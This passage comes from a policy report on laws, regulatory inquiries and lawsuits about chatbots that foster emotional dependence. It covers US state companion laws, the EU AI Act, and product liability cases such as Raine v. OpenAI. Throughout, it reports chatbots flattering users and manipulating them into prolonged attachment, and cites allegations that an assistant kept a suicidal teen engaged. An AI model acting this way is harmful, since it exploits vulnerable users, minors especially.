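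Other states have since taken up the idea for minors. Chatbot laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* requires reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that make a chatbot "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with a minor. Washington also requires hourly reminders for minors and protocols to identify eating disorders, and Oregon requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. California's governor signed further limits on teenagers' interactions with chatbots in September 2026, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

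Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared the Chinese draft with New York's and California's laws. Xin concluded that American law lets users decide how close they get to a chatbot and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. That describes those two laws fairly, but not Washington's, which limits the relationship itself, at least for minors.

### Do break reminders work?

New York requires a notice that the user isn't communicating with a human. It must appear at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice is required at most once a day, and again at least every three hours. Alex Bores, a state lawmaker, told Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*) that people know they're talking to AI but start treating it as human, and that a reminder interrupts the growing attachment. This is a plausible rationale for the law, but it isn't evidence that the law works.

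The timing looks wrong for the effects researchers have measured. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became more attached to relationship-seeking models after talking to them for five to ten minutes each weekday. At that length, nobody would have come close to two or three hours in one sitting, and the total over four weeks was less than three and a half hours. New York's daily notice would have appeared, but the participants already knew they were talking to AI.

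Encouraging human contact didn't prevent dependence in the trial by Fang and colleagues either. That trial didn't test break reminders, though, so they might still help, especially the small group of people who chat for hours without stopping, for whom a pop-up would be little burden.

A reminder may work better if it tells people something new. Maier and colleagues showed learners messages about their own use of help, which made them less likely to ask for full answers. This suggests that a monthly summary of someone's own use might help more than repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't a person. A legislature could require companies to test several reminders on randomly chosen users and keep the one that helps most.

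### The FTC's questions and the EU's ban on manipulation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has asked developers questions that bear more directly on slow or hidden harm than most statutes do. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they "monetize user engagement" and how they "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment", with a particular interest in children and teenagers.

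It matters that the FTC asked about both, because the answers could show whether the managers who see return visits also see evidence of harm. The FTC used a power that lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies have to answer, but the orders don't require them to start measuring anything or to change their products.

The European Union's AI Act has a broader ban that isn't limited to companions or minors. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability,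 or social or economic situation. The preamble's explanation of these bans includes harms "that may be accumulated over time".

That could cover an assistant that gradually persuades someone to cut off their family. It's less clear that it covers unintended flattery that emerged because a company kept picking the most popular model. A regulator would have to show that the flattery amounted to a manipulative technique and that it changed users' decisions. The maximum fine for a violation is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

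The Act's duty to monitor systems after release is narrower, applying only to providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or exam grading. A general chat assistant doesn't normally count as one. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, but losing touch with friends over a year isn't an incident that anyone could date and report. The European Commission has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design in consumer products.

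### When is a chatbot's design defective?

Product liability lets people seek compensation for harm from a defective product, even if no statute bans the feature that harmed them. In California, a jury can find a design defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It can also do so if the plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm and the company then fails to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury can consider how likely and serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would have cost.

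In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put engagement and session length first (Fortune, 2025). They also point to a possible safer design, arguing that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

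For approval-seeking, the safer alternative may be an older version of the same assistant. OpenAI replaced the flattering GPT-4o update within days in April 2025, so it could hardly argue that a less flattering version was infeasible. But Raine died before that update came out, so it can't have contributed to his death. A plaintiff has to connect the harm to the version the user had at the time, which is difficult when a company changes its models every few months.

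Hidden user context also raises the question of what the company should have foreseen. OpenAI is asking a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company could make a similar argument about a user who never mentioned taking insulin. But with hundreds of millions of users, it can foresee that some people who ask for a fasting plan take insulin, even if it can't tell which ones. A jury weighing risks and benefits might accept a full plan with a prominent warning but reject the same plan without one.

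Courts also have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

It's hard to say which side of that line flattery falls on. A company that picks a tone by A/B test has made a design choice, but users experience the tone as words, and a defendant will argue that words express ideas. *Garcia* won't resolve the question. The parties settled, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in February, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or caused the death.

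*Raine* is still pending. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated it with other claims, for a total of twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The cases were still at an early stage in August, when the judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. Lawyers filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the group.

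### Proving that the assistant caused the harm

In most civil cases, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not contributed to the harm. In *Raine*, OpenAI disputes that its conduct contributed to Adam Raine's death by suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having significant risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used it.

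A user's earlier risk factors don't rule out a developer's liability. In California, a cause has to be a substantial factor in the harm, but it doesn't have to be the only one. A defendant also generally can't avoid paying damages because the victim was unusually vulnerable. The jury still has to decide whether the assistant made a real difference, and a history of distress makes that harder to judge.

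Statistics from large studies may not settle it either. Suppose an assistant raises the yearly risk of a severe mental health crisis from p to q and doesn't prevent any crises. Among users who have one, the share whose crisis the assistant caused is

(q − p) / q.

If an assistant raises the risk of a crisis from 0.15% to 0.18%, it accounts for 0.03 / 0.18, or about 17%, of the crises among its users. On these figures alone, any one plaintiff's crisis probably had another cause. The share passes 50% only when the assistant more than doubles the risk, a threshold courts have often used in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals.

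Among 800 million users, the same increase would mean that the assistant caused 240,000 additional crises a year. None of the people harmed could win a lawsuit with the statistics alone.

Individual evidence can change this. A jury can learn much more from a transcript of an assistant helping someone plan a suicide than from an average. Slow harm leaves weaker evidence. Someone who gradually stopped phoning friends may have a thousand harmless chats about recipes and laptops, along with a new job and a divorce that could also explain the change. Damages are also hard to calculate when the harm is having slightly fewer friends.

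California's SB 243 makes damages a little easier to claim, because a person injured by a violation can seek at least $1,000 per violation without proving a larger loss. They must still show that the violation injured them, and the law doesn't require developers to prevent dependence.

Courts are resolving such questions slowly in the litigation over social media, and the products in dispute keep changing in the meantime. A Los Angeles court is coordinating nearly 3,000 cases about social media addiction and has scheduled more test trials for 2027, according to Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027*.

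State attorneys general can avoid part of the causation problem by suing over what a company told the public. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. The main accusation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A deception claim depends mostly on whether those statements were misleading, so a state doesn't usually have to prove what caused one person's decline.

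The states also present sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to increase engagement and build dependence. They mention harm to critical thinking, which the companion laws barely address. These are still allegations. If the states win on deception alone, a company might respond by promising less about safety and leaving the assistant as it is. To prevent that, a court order or settlement would also have to cover the assistant's design.

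### Privacy, free speech and cost

A law that requires developers to detect dependence also requires them to examine users' private conversations. China's measures require providers to collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. If a user is clearly in life-threatening danger, the provider must intervene and notify the guardian or contact. As with ChatGPT's parental alerts, the person notified may be the one endangering the user, so a safer law would let trained staff choose a different contact.

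Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Chinese measures for using too narrow a standard to identify vulnerable groups. They want regulators to consider people's mental condition as well. That would protect more of the people at risk, but providers would have to infer or ask about something much more private than age.

Privacy rules can also make harm harder to measure. China's measures generally forbid providers from training models on sensitive personal information from conversations without separate consent. This protection is reasonable, but it would limit any attempt to train an assistant on its users' long-term well-being.

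In the United States, free speech is probably the most serious legal objection to such rules. A required notice compels a company to speak, though courts tend to be more tolerant of short, factual disclosures. A ban on manipulative emotional language goes further, because officials have to decide which expressions of warmth are acceptable. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The judge wasn't prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. Other courts don't have to follow that decision, and a later ruling could go the other way.

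Rules about how a company chooses its models may be easier to defend. A legislature could require a company to test for dependence before a launch and keep the results, without dictating what the assistant says. Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reports that a California judge drew a related distinction. The judge tentatively ruled that claims about TikTok's addictive features could proceed despite a federal law that shields platforms from liability for other people's posts.

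Compliance also costs more per user for small companies. If detection systems, assessments and legal advice cost $1 million a year, that's $100 per user for a start-up with 10,000 users and one cent per user for a company with 100 million. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that the Chinese draft would cause serious difficulties for start-ups that make emotional companions or AI toys. The final measures still require an assessment at launch, however few users a service has.

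American companies face a growing number of overlapping state rules. By June 2026, there were 78 chatbot bills in 27 states, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026). A company might have to show a reminder every hour in one state and every three hours in another, while nobody checks whether either schedule helps. Legislatures could reduce the burden by agreeing on one set of definitions and imposing expensive duties, such as long-term studies, only on companies with enough users for the results to be informative.
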